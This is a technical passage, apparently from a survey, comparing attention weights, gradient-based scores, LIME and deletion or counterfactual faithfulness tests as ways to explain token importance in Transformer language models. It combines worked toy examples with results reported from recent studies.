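The 2019 evidence came from models with one or two attention layers and from tasks with a few possible answers. Serrano and Smith warned that their test would not suit language modelling, because with a large vocabulary almost any change can alter the most likely word. Applying the results to a large Transformer therefore requires separate evidence.

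The objection that attention may be unnecessary is the one that applies least to Transformers. Neely and colleagues compared ordinary attention with equal weights on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Equal weights reduced a BiLSTM's accuracy only from 66.7 to 65.9 per cent, but that of DistilBERT, a Transformer, from 77.9 to 59.9. On film-review sentences, however, DistilBERT lost only about two points. A Transformer depends on attention to connect words, so its weights can matter a great deal to the computation, and shuffling them would probably do more damage than it did in a BiLSTM. But a large weight does not necessarily mark an important input word.

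The mixing problem carries over fully and gets worse with each layer. Users also have to combine the weights of many heads. A model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer has 1,152 heads.

Averaging is the simplest way to combine attention weights across heads, but it treats all heads as equally important. Kadem and Zheng describe experiments in which Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time. Most removals made little difference, and the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the ones that mattered most.

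Attention rollout, the method that Neely and colleagues used for DistilBERT, follows the weights from layer to layer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists it as one of two methods that have become standard for Transformers, along with relevance propagation. If $A^{(\ell)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $\ell$ and $I$ stands for the residual path, which carries each vector forward unchanged, rollout computes

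$$\tilde A = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \tfrac12\left(A^{(\ell)} + I\right)$$

In a left-to-right model with a two-token prompt, the second token might give the first a weight of 0.6 and itself 0.4 in every layer. Averaging with the residual path turns these into 0.3 and 0.7. After two layers, the first token's share is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and after ten layers it is 0.97. The share keeps growing because the first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. Rollout in a deep left-to-right model therefore favours the start of the prompt, even without attention sinks. DistilBERT reads in both directions and does not have this bias. Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. Liu and colleagues conclude that such scores take little compute but do not directly measure a token's causal influence on the output.

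More recent work suggests that attention weights do contain useful information if one knows which heads to read. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, a report of an American football game and asked for a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attended to the three distances that the answer mentioned, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. The token with the highest average score across all heads seemed arbitrary.

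Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_i^{(\ell,h)}$$

Here $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $i$, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a learned coefficient. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples, blocked a random half of the tokens 32 times in each, and fitted the scores to the resulting changes in the answer's probability. This requires about 64,000 forward passes for each model. Afterwards, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one forward pass.

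They tested AT2 on Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and a small reasoning model, using tasks such as summarising news and answering questions about a text. They measured how far the answer's probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat both average attention and the L1 norm of the gradient, and did nearly as well as a method that performs many removals for each new answer. Average attention did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini.

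This result weakens the claim that there is no reason to use attention to find important tokens. However, the comparison favours AT2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained it to predict the effects of removal, while a gradient norm has no sign and describes only small changes. A signed gradient score might have done better. The researchers also removed tokens by blocking attention to them, which acts on the weights AT2 uses. Most importantly, the evidence that AT2's scores are faithful comes from the removal experiments. Without them, a user would not know which heads to trust, and a raw attention map does not show this.

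*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images, using the attention weights of 1,152 heads to predict the effect of blocking parts of the picture. The training examples come only from cases the model answered correctly, so the predictions may be less reliable for wrong answers, which are often the ones that most need explaining.

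Other researchers use gradients to supply the missing information. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) multiply each attention weight by the slope of the output with respect to that weight, set negative slopes to zero, and average over heads and layers. A head that has no effect on the output then adds nothing to the average, however large its weights. Eggen and colleagues accept that attention weights do not directly determine a token's contribution to the output, and they present attention as a supplement to established methods.

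*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) provides indirect evidence on raw attention in current models. It tests whether an open language model can stand in for a closed one when researchers want to explain an answer, by comparing pairs of models on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The median agreement between models on the effects of removing text was 0.451 for whole sentences but only 0.168 for single words. Agreement between the models' attention, both averaged and rolled out, hardly changed. Two models can therefore have similar attention maps for the same words but respond differently when those words are removed.

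Single words usually have small effects, and random variation in those small effects would also lower the agreement. But the sentence experiment suggests another reason. The models largely agreed on how strongly removing text disturbed their internal vectors, but they agreed much less on whether the disturbance pushed the answer towards yes or no. An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show that direction.

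## Gradient and attention compared inside one attention layer

The experiments on attention measured how far attention weights and gradients disagree, but the researchers could not derive the disagreement from the models' equations. In a model with a single attention layer, we can write both quantities in one formula. Lopardo and colleagues proved such a formula for a model that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

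### One formula for both scores

The classifier represents each token $t$ by a vector $e_t$, the sum of the token's embedding and a position vector. Each of its several attention heads takes its query $q$ from a special marker that stands for the whole text. With keys $k_t = W_k e_t$ and values $v_t = W_v e_t$, the head turns the attention scores $s_t = q\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d}$ into weights $\alpha_t$ and takes the weighted average of the values, as usual. An output layer $W_\ell$ converts each head's average into a number. The model's output is the mean of these numbers, and a positive output means a favourable review.

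Take a single head, and let $u_t = W_\ell v_t$ be the number that the output layer would produce from token $t$'s value alone. The output is then $f = \sum_j \alpha_j u_j$. A change in $e_t$ affects this sum both through $u_t$ and through the score $s_t$, on which all the weights depend, so the product rule gives

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\,\nabla u_t + \Big(\sum_j u_j\,\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial s_t}\Big)\nabla s_t$$

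Raising one score in a softmax increases that token's weight and reduces all the others. The slope of $\alpha_t$ with respect to $s_t$ is $\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t)$, and the slope of any other weight $\alpha_j$ is $-\alpha_j\alpha_t$. The sum in brackets is therefore

$$\alpha_t u_t - \alpha_t\sum_j \alpha_j u_j = \alpha_t\,(u_t - f)$$

The slopes of $u_t$ and $s_t$ come directly from their definitions, so

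$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\Big[\underbrace{W_v^\top W_\ell^\top}_{\text{value term}} + \underbrace{(u_t - f)\,\frac{W_k^\top q}{\sqrt{d}}}_{\text{weight term}}\Big]$$

With several heads, we compute this for each head, using that head's own output in place of $f$, and take the mean.

The value term describes how the output layer responds when the token's value changes and its weight stays the same. The weight term describes the effect of shifting attention to the token from the other tokens, which raises the output only if the token's number, $u_t$, is above the current average. The same comparison with the average appears in the training gradients derived in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025). Training raises the attention scores of positions whose values reduce the error more than the average value does, and lowers the scores of the rest.

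### Holding the weights fixed

If we treat the attention weights as constants, only the value term of the gradient remains. Jain and Wallace did this when they blocked the gradient at the attention layer.

With their averaging encoder, this made gradients and attention agree partly by construction. In the one-head model, the vector $W_v^\top W_\ell^\top$ is the same for every token, so ranking tokens by the norm of the blocked gradient gives exactly the same ranking as attention, whether or not the attention weights identify the important words. Jain and Wallace used gradient × input, which also depends on each token's embedding, so their correlations were only partly fixed in advance.

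The weight $\alpha_t$ also multiplies the full gradient. Lopardo and colleagues think this explains part of the correlation between gradients and attention, though they warn that it may not hold in deeper models.

### Three words

Suppose a review consists of the words "film", "superb" and "dull". Each word has two coordinates, a value $v$ and an attention score $s$, and the output is $\sum_t \alpha_t v_t$. The values are 1, 3 and −3. The scores are ln 7, ln 2 and 0, so the softmax gives weights $\alpha_t$ of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the output is 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.

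The formula gives a slope of $\alpha_t$ for a word's value and $\alpha_t(v_t - 1)$ for its score. The last column of the table shows how much the output falls if we remove the word and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one.

| Word | Attention weight | Slope for value | Slope for score | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Fall on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
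| superb | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| dull | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.41 | −0.30 | −0.44 |

"Film" has 70 per cent of the attention, yet removing it leaves the output at 1. Its weight passes to "superb" and "dull" in the ratio two to one, and their weighted average is (2 × 3 − 3)/3 = 1. Removing "superb" halves the output to 0.5, and removing "dull" raises it to 1.44.

The gradient norm ranks the three words in the same order as attention does, so it is no better at showing that "film" is dispensable. Gradient × input does better because it ranks "superb" first and gives "dull" a negative score. But it still gives "film" 0.70, which is how much the output would fall if the word's value dropped to zero and its weight stayed at 0.7. Removing the word is a different change because it also removes the weight.

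Whether gradient × input has the correct signs also depends on where zero falls on the scale of attention scores. Subtracting ln 7 from all three scores doesn't change the weights, the output, the gradients or the removal effects. But it changes gradient × input to 0.70, 0.10 and 0.48, so "dull" now appears to support a favourable rating.

### The slope that predicts removal

One column of the table does predict the effect of removal. Let $m$ be the output without token $t$. The original output mixes the token's value with $m$:

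$$f = \alpha_t v_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,m \quad\Rightarrow\quad f - m = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(v_t - f)$$

The right-hand side is the slope for the attention score divided by $1-\alpha_t$. For "superb" it is 0.4/0.8 = 0.50, and for "dull" it is −0.4/0.9 = −0.44. In this model, the part of the gradient that disappears when we hold attention fixed therefore determines the effect of removing a token. The slope always has the same sign as this effect but understates it for heavily weighted tokens. At a weight of 0.99, the slope is a hundredth of the fall in the output.

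*DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) and *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) use this removal formula to save memory. A language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it writes, and both methods delete those expected to matter least. Bilal and colleagues point out that a token matters to a head's output only if it gets a noticeable weight and its value differs from that output.

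It is less clear how much this improves on attention weights in practice. When DropKV kept 5 or 10 per cent of the stored tokens, it was more accurate than the rival methods Bilal and colleagues tested. But when they tested its parts separately, the removal formula helped only slightly. Most of the gain came from computing the weights with queries from a trial answer instead of the end of the prompt. Deleting the least important of thousands of tokens is also a different task from finding the few that explain an answer.

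Removal effects aren't additive either. Without "superb" and "dull", the output is still 1, because only "film" remains. So "film" alone is enough to produce the output, although the output would be the same without it. Someone who asks which words suffice for the prediction could reasonably choose "film", which has the highest attention weight.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a more common case in which removing a heavily weighted token doesn't change the output. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.5 and values of 1, and a third has a weight close to 0 and a value of 0. Removing either of the first two shifts its weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. For the same reason, the slope of the output with respect to either token's score is almost zero.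 The output drops to 0 only when both tokens are removed.

Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern among the most influential attention weights of several open language models. They found it in every input, on average 65 to 1,200 times, depending on the model and data set. The counts depend on their cut-offs for a noticeable weight and for similar values, but the pattern is clearly not rare. To correct for the pattern, they flatten the softmax during the backward pass, so that tokens with small weights and different values count for more. The altered slope approximates the effect of changing several scores together. They acknowledge that this is not always the right quantity, because a user may have in mind a change that would affect only one score.

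### Replacing a word

The value and weight terms are slopes, so they can be inaccurate for a change as large as replacing a word. Suppose "slow", with a value of −1 and a score of 0, replaces "superb". Using the gradient, the predicted fall is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 from the change in value plus 0.4 × ln 2 = 0.277 from the change in score, or 1.077 in total, while the actual fall is 0.667.

*DeltaTrace* divides the actual change exactly by using averages of the two runs:

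$$\Delta f = \sum_j \bar\alpha_j\,\Delta v_j + \sum_j \bar v_j\,\Delta\alpha_j$$

A bar marks the mean of a quantity before and after the replacement, and $\Delta$ marks its change. In the example, the new value accounts for 0.622 of the fall and the shift in weights for 0.044. The two parts add up exactly to the fall, but splitting the joint effect of the two changes equally between them is a convention. Calculating the parts also requires running the model on the replacement, whereas calculating the gradient requires only the original text.

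### An output layer that ignores the values

Suppose the output layer multiplies the head's average by a constant $c$. With $c = 1$, the table is unchanged. With $c = -1$, every slope changes sign, so "superb" counts against a favourable rating and "dull" counts for it. With $c = 0$, the output is 0 for any text, so every gradient is zero. In all three cases the attention weights stay at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, because they depend only on the query and the keys.

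When $c$ is 0, the model's output doesn't depend on any word, yet "film" still has an attention weight of 0.7. A large attention weight therefore can't prove that the output depends on a token, but a nonzero gradient can.

A trained model is unlikely to have an output layer that ignores everything, but large attention weights on values that contribute very little are common. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the length of the vector that each token contributes to a head's output in BERT. The marker that separates two passages received large weights, but its vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were largest (rank correlation −0.69), so it contributed little. They also cite an earlier finding that changing the size of these weights did not affect BERT's predictions.

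Attention sinks at the start of a text show a similar pattern in newer models. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that almost 80 per cent of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the marker at the start of a typical prompt. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens.

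A token with a value of zero can still affect the output, because its attention weight reduces the weights of the other tokens. If the value of "film" were 0, the output would be 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and removing "film" would raise it to 1. The full gradient reflects this effect, since the slope for the score of "film" is 0.7 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.21.

Measurements of each token's contribution, such as those of Kobayashi and colleagues, leave out this effect. Barbero and colleagues found evidence that it matters in Gemma 7B. When they removed the start marker, the model spread its attention more evenly over the other tokens, and changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", altered the other tokens' internal vectors much more. The marker seems to limit how much information the tokens exchange, even though its own value contributes little.

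### Small weights and other routes

The output can depend on a token even if its attention weight is small. "Dull" has half the weight of "superb", but removing it has almost as large an effect because its value is further from the average. However, $\alpha_t$ multiplies both terms in this formula, so a token with a weight close to zero has a gradient close to zero unless its value is extreme.

That limit applies only because the formula holds the query fixed. The query comes from a token too, and changing that token changes all the attention scores at once. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) calculates this route separately from the route through the keys. In the notation used above, the slope with respect to the query is

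$$\nabla_q f = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_j \alpha_j\,(u_j - f)\,k_j$$

This sum treats the weight on the token that supplies the query like any other weight. In "The capital of France is", the query for the next word comes from "is". The head could put almost no weight on "is", and "is" could still strongly affect the output by determining which other words the head attends to.

In deeper models, information can take more routes between positions. Suppose that in the second layer, the position of "is" gives "capital" a weight of only 0.01 but gives "France" 0.65. If the position of "France" gave "capital" a weight of 0.5 in the first layer, information from "capital" could reach "is" through "France". The product of the weights on this route is 0.325, more than thirty times the direct weight.

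Barbero and colleagues prove an upper bound on how sensitive one position can be to another. The bound adds up such products over every path through the heads, layers and residual connections. To keep the result simple, they leave out the slopes of the softmax, so the bound covers a token's effect through the values but not its effect through changing the attention weights.

A small gradient doesn't rule out dependence either, and the formula shows how a token with a substantial weight can have one. In the three-word example, value and score are separate coordinates, so the gradient norm can't be smaller than the attention weight. In a real model, both come from the same embedding, so the value and weight terms can cancel. They nearly do in the earlier toy head with the numbers 4 and 0, where a token's score was 0.275 times its number. The second token has a weight of 0.25, but its slope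 is only 0.25 × (1 + 0.275 × (0 − 3)) = 0.044, because raising its number increases its contribution but also takes weight away from the token with the larger number.

### LIME and a deeper model

Lopardo and colleagues also derived a formula for LIME, which blanks out words instead of using gradients. For one head, the score of a word that occurs once is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac32\,\big(\alpha_t u_t - \alpha^{h}_t u^{h}_t\big)$$

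where $h$ marks the weight and the number that LIME's replacement, an unknown-word token, would have in the same position. LIME therefore compares what the word contributes with what its replacement would contribute. The product $\alpha_t u_t$ also appears in gradient × input, which in this model equals $\alpha_t u_t + \alpha_t(u_t - f)s_t$. Both scores take account of the output layer and can be negative, while an attention weight does neither.

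The LIME formula has no term for attention that moves to other words, because the proof assumes a long text in which no word has a dominant weight, so replacing one word hardly changes the other weights. Lopardo and colleagues say that a token has no influence on the model's output when the output layer maps its value to zero. This is nearly true if the token's weight is tiny, but not if it is 0.7, as the diluting effect of "film" shows.

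They conclude that gradients and LIME offer more valuable insights than attention weights alone. Their formulas support this for signs and the output layer. But the formulas don't show that a gradient norm ranks words better than attention does, and in the three-word example it ranks them no better.

The gradient formula is exact, but only for a model with one attention layer and no residual connections, normalisation or feed-forward network. Lopardo and colleagues say that residual connections would be easy to include because they are linear. Additional layers are harder to include, partly because errors in approximations such as the LIME formula could build up across layers.

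Their one experiment on a deeper model used a classifier with six layers of six heads, which was 82.22 per cent accurate on film reviews. For a single unfavourable review, they compared LIME's scores with the average attention weights in the first layer. The correlation was −0.424, or 0.672 when they ignored the signs of LIME's scores. Attention in that layer therefore carried some information about which words mattered in this review, but not about which rating they supported. The experiment did not include gradients, so it doesn't show whether gradients and attention are related in a similar way in a deeper model.

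## Whether gradient scores predict the effect of removing tokens

People often read a gradient map as a list of the words whose removal would change the answer. A formula gives the effect of removing a token when a model has a single attention layer, but to test this reading in a model with dozens of layers, researchers have to remove tokens and measure what happens.

### The deletion test

In the standard test, a researcher ranks the input tokens by score, blanks a fixed share from the top of the ranking and records how far the log-probability of the output falls. Liu and colleagues, for example, replace the embeddings of the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zeros. They combine the three results into one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

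$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \sum_i \tfrac12\,(k_{i+1}-k_i)\,(\Delta_i+\Delta_{i+1})$$

Here $k_i$ is the share of tokens blanked and $\Delta_i$ is the resulting change in the log-probability of the correct next token. If the log-probability changes by −2, −3 and −5 at the three shares, the AOPC is ½ × 0.05 × (−5) + ½ × 0.10 × (−8) = −0.525. A more negative AOPC is better, because it means the method found tokens that the model's prediction depended on.

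DeYoung and colleagues introduced two related measures in 2020. If $p(x)$ is the probability of the prediction given the text $x$, and $r$ is the set of tokens a method selects, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r \text{ alone})$$

High comprehensiveness means that removing the selected tokens weakens the prediction. Sufficiency close to zero means that the selected tokens alone are enough to produce the prediction.

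These measures can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier's output is $8\min(1, a+b) + 3c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for "superb", "brilliant" and "recommended". Each variable is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is blank. With all three words present, the output is 11. Either of the first two words is enough to reach the cap, so both have zero slope, and gradient × input gives scores of 0, 0 and 3. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives 4, 4 and 3.

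| Test | Fall in output, gradient × input | Fall in output, integrated gradients | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top word | 3 | 0 | Gradient × input |
| Remove the top two words | 3 | 8 | Integrated gradients |
| Keep only the top word | 8 | 3 | Integrated gradients |

Both results are correct. Gradient × input finds the one word whose removal matters by itself, and integrated gradients finds the pair of words that matters most when removed together.

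### Input reduction and the first comparisons

In 2018, Feng and colleagues ran the test in the opposite direction, repeatedly removing the word with the lowest gradient-based score as long as the prediction stayed the same. This procedure, which they called input reduction, often left nonsense where the important words should have remained, and the model still classified it confidently. One model gave the same answer to "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" when the question was cut to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

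The model had never seen one-word questions in training, and Feng and colleagues linked the result to overconfidence on unfamiliar input. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the gradient missed the important words. Neither input reduction nor the deletion test can distinguish a bad explanation from odd model behaviour on broken text.

Two years later, Atanasova and colleagues compared gradient-based methods with methods that remove words or fit a simpler model. They judged the gradient-based methods best overall across three text classification tasks and three kinds of network. In one of their tests, they masked increasing shares of the highest-scoring words.

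Their conclusion applied to classifiers with a few possible labels. Researchers have since run deletion tests on models that predict the next token, found ways to change words while keeping the text coherent, and tested attention again as an alternative. On the newer evidence, no family of methods is best in general.

### Six language models and two kinds of blank

Liu and colleagues tested their Jacobian Scopes on six small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 passages from each of two data sets, LAMBADA and IWSLT2017. LAMBADA contains story passages whose last word people can guess only if they read the whole passage. IWSLT2017 pairs German text with an English translation, and the model must predict the last English word.

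The older methods in the comparison were integrated gradients, with 20 steps from a zero baseline, and a version of gradient × input that takes the length of the vector of products instead of their sum, so its scores have no sign. The table shows the AOPC for the three larger models, with Semantic Scope listed as the gradient norm. For the last row, Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with the model's padding token instead of zeros.

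| Model and task | Random | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Gradient norm | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | −0.19 | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | −0.20 | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.20 | −1.15 |
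| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −0.99 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation, padding | −0.14 | −0.42 | −0.43 | −0.42 | −0.48 | −0.46 |

When zeros replaced the removed tokens, every gradient method did much better than random choice in all 12 combinations of model and data set. This is good evidence that the slope at an input carries information about the effect of a much larger change.

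The gradient methods differ less from one another than from random choice. Liu and colleagues compared the best of three Scopes with the better of two older methods, passage by passage, and the Scope did significantly better in 10 of the 12 combinations. Its average lead in those 10 was between 0.03 and 0.16, whereas the older method's lead over random choice was between about 0.6 and 1.4. They picked both methods on the same passages they used for the comparison, which slightly favours the Scopes because there were more of them to pick from.

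Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope did surprisingly well, given that the test measures the probability of the correct word and neither method uses that word. Liu and colleagues suggest that likely predictions depend most on the tokens that shift the whole distribution.

Integrated gradients clearly beat the other methods for one pairing of model and task, Gemma-3 4B on translation. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is due to Gemma-3's design, which alternates five layers of short-range attention with one layer of full attention. But the lead disappeared when they replaced the removed tokens with padding instead of zero embeddings, so the choice of replacement must matter too. Integrated gradients measured importance relative to zero embeddings, which were also the replacement in the main test. Enguehard's tests with mask tokens raised a similar concern. Using the same zeros for both can't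 be a large advantage everywhere, though, because integrated gradients did poorly on LLaMA-3.2 3B with either replacement.

On Gemma-3 1B, the padding version of the translation test hardly distinguished between methods. Random choice scored −0.85, and every other method scored between −1.02 and −1.04. Liu and colleagues did not test attention weights.

### Blanked text and edited text

Blanking out tokens can change a model's output simply because the resulting text is unfamiliar to the model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this problem occurs in film-review sentences. They counted an altered sentence as abnormal if the model gave it a lower probability than 99 per cent of the originals.

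For an off-the-shelf chat version of Gemma 2B, replacing the tokens with the largest gradient norms by an unknown-word token made 97.5 per cent of the sentences abnormal. Using a mask token instead made 94.8 per cent abnormal, blocking attention to the tokens 80.9 per cent, and deleting them 19.9 per cent. For a version fine-tuned on the task, the rate was at most 2.3 per cent for any replacement Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh reported on these sentences. The fine-tuned model may still not handle masked text normally. As they point out, fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to unusual text, so its own probabilities may be a poor way to detect it.

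Their solution is to rewrite the important words instead of blanking them. They trained a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. The test masks the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest attribution scores, and the editor fills the gaps with words that suit the opposite label, or the second most likely label if there are more than two. If the first model's prediction doesn't change, the test masks another 10 per cent, up to 50 per cent. A better attribution method should need fewer edits to change the prediction. For the chat model, 1.3 to 10.9 per cent of the edited sentences were abnormal.

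The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked across 200 examples for each task, using the smallest of the three editors. SST-2 and IMDb contain film reviews, and AG News contains news stories on four topics.

| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDb, fine-tuned | AG News, fine-tuned | SST-2, chat | IMDb, chat | AG News, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
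| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Blanking one token at a time | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

On the fine-tuned model, the gradient norm was clearly useful for film reviews, while integrated gradients was about as good as random choice. But Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps for integrated gradients, compared with the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed, so the weak result may be due to a rough approximation. On the chat model, all the methods were much closer to random, and on AG News none was consistently better. The ranking of methods stayed similar across the three editors, but on the chat model it changed a great deal with the kind of blank used.

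Using edited text avoids one problem, but the test then measures partly which words a prediction relied on and partly where new evidence can be added. For example, an editor can turn "The film was long" into a negative review by replacing "long" with "dreadful", even if "long" had little to do with the original prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the first model. They did not include attention in their tests.

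### Models that accept masked text

Another reply to the objection is to train the model on inputs with missing tokens. Earlier researchers removed the supposedly important tokens from the training data and retrained the model. Madsen and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, that the pattern of removed words can leak the correct label, and that the retrained model is no longer the one being explained. They instead fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to handle inputs with any share of tokens masked. This did not reduce its accuracy on unmasked text on the 16 data sets they used, and a statistical test found that masked inputs were now normal for the model in nearly all cases.

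The deletion test masks more and more tokens until none are left, recalculating the scores after each round. Recalculating matters when words are redundant. Once "superb" is masked, "brilliant" may become the most important word in the review, and scores from the original text wouldn't show that. The test then measures the area between the model's performance curve and the curve for random masking. A larger area is better, and a negative one means the method did worse than random masking.

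| Method | SST-2 | SST-2, signs ignored | bAbI-2 | bAbI-2, signs ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | – | 12.2 | – | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input | −3.7 | 7.1 | 19.7 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 29.1 |
| Masking one token at a time | 51.6 | 16.6 | 40.2 | 28.5 |
| Search for the best masking order | 56.4 | – | 41.1 | – |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods based on masking are consistently the most faithful. Part of their advantage comes from the test itself, because these methods measure the effect of masking and one of them directly optimises the test score. On bAbI-2, a synthetic reasoning task, integrated gradients did as well as masking single tokens.

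Much of the apparent weakness of gradient norms in this test also seems to come from their lack of a sign. With a signed score, the words that support the correct label can be removed first while those that count against it stay in place, so performance falls faster. When Madsen and colleagues ignored the signs, single-token masking's large lead over the gradient norm on SST-2 shrank to a few points.

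Signed gradient × input did worse than chance on SST-2. This may be because RoBERTa, like BERT, normalises its summed embeddings before the first layer, although Madsen and colleagues did not test this. Their results apply only to models with this special fine-tuning, which they expect to be harder to add to models that generate text from left to right. None of the nine scores they compared was an attention weight.

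### Keeping the same amount of text

Some tests use the scores as probabilities instead of choosing a cut-off such as 20 per cent. If a token has a score of 0.8, the test keeps its embedding with probability 0.8 and otherwise sets it to zero. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that these tests are unfair to methods whose scores are low on average, because they keep less text for those methods.

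On IMDb reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, gradient × input kept 19 and attention kept 17. Random scores reached 0.132 on soft sufficiency, where higher is better, compared with 0.086 for gradient × input and 0.052 for attention. Since random scores beat both methods so easily, the test is measuring the amount of text kept rather than the quality of the explanation.

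Huang and Chan correct the problem by raising every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, which they choose separately for each method so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method scores three tokens 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, and another scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Both rank the tokens in the same order, but the first keeps 1.1 tokens on average and the second keeps 1.6. Taking square roots ($\alpha = ½$) turns the first set of scores into the second, and the two methods then get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the resulting curve.

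They included raw attention from the last layer for comparison. The table shows some of their results, with higher numbers better in every row. They removed tokens from the top of the ranking, 5 per cent at a time, and the deletion rows show how often the predicted label changed. The averages cover IMDb, SST-2 and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The last two rows use the controlled measures on five data sets.

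| Test | Attention | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, deletion, average | 0.276 | 0.265 | 0.245 | 0.246 | 0.231 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, deletion, BoolQ only | 0.239 | 0.296 | 0.285 | 0.296 | 0.229 |
| Mistral 7B, deletion, average | 0.302 | 0.260 | 0.252 | 0.259 | 0.238 |
| Mistral 7B, deletion, BoolQ only | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.281 | 0.306 | 0.234 |
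| Llama 3.1 70B, controlled comprehensiveness | 0.416 | 0.372 | 0.366 | 0.385 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, controlled sufficiency | 0.619 | 0.595 | 0.601 | 0.603 | 0.510 |

Attention did better than the gradient methods on average in the deletion test, but worse on BoolQ. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it did better on both controlled measures, and two of the three gradient methods scored slightly below random choice on comprehensiveness. These results are evidence against a general rule that gradients find important tokens better than attention does. They also don't show that attention maps are generally reliable, since average attention did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini in the removal tests of Cohen-Wang and colleagues.

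Part of attention's success may come from attention sinks. If the deletions included the marker at the start of the prompt, deleting tokens in order of attention would probably remove it early. This would change how the model spreads its attention over the other tokens, as Barbero and colleagues found, so the prediction could change even though the marker carries no evidence about the answer. Huang and Chan did not check for this effect.

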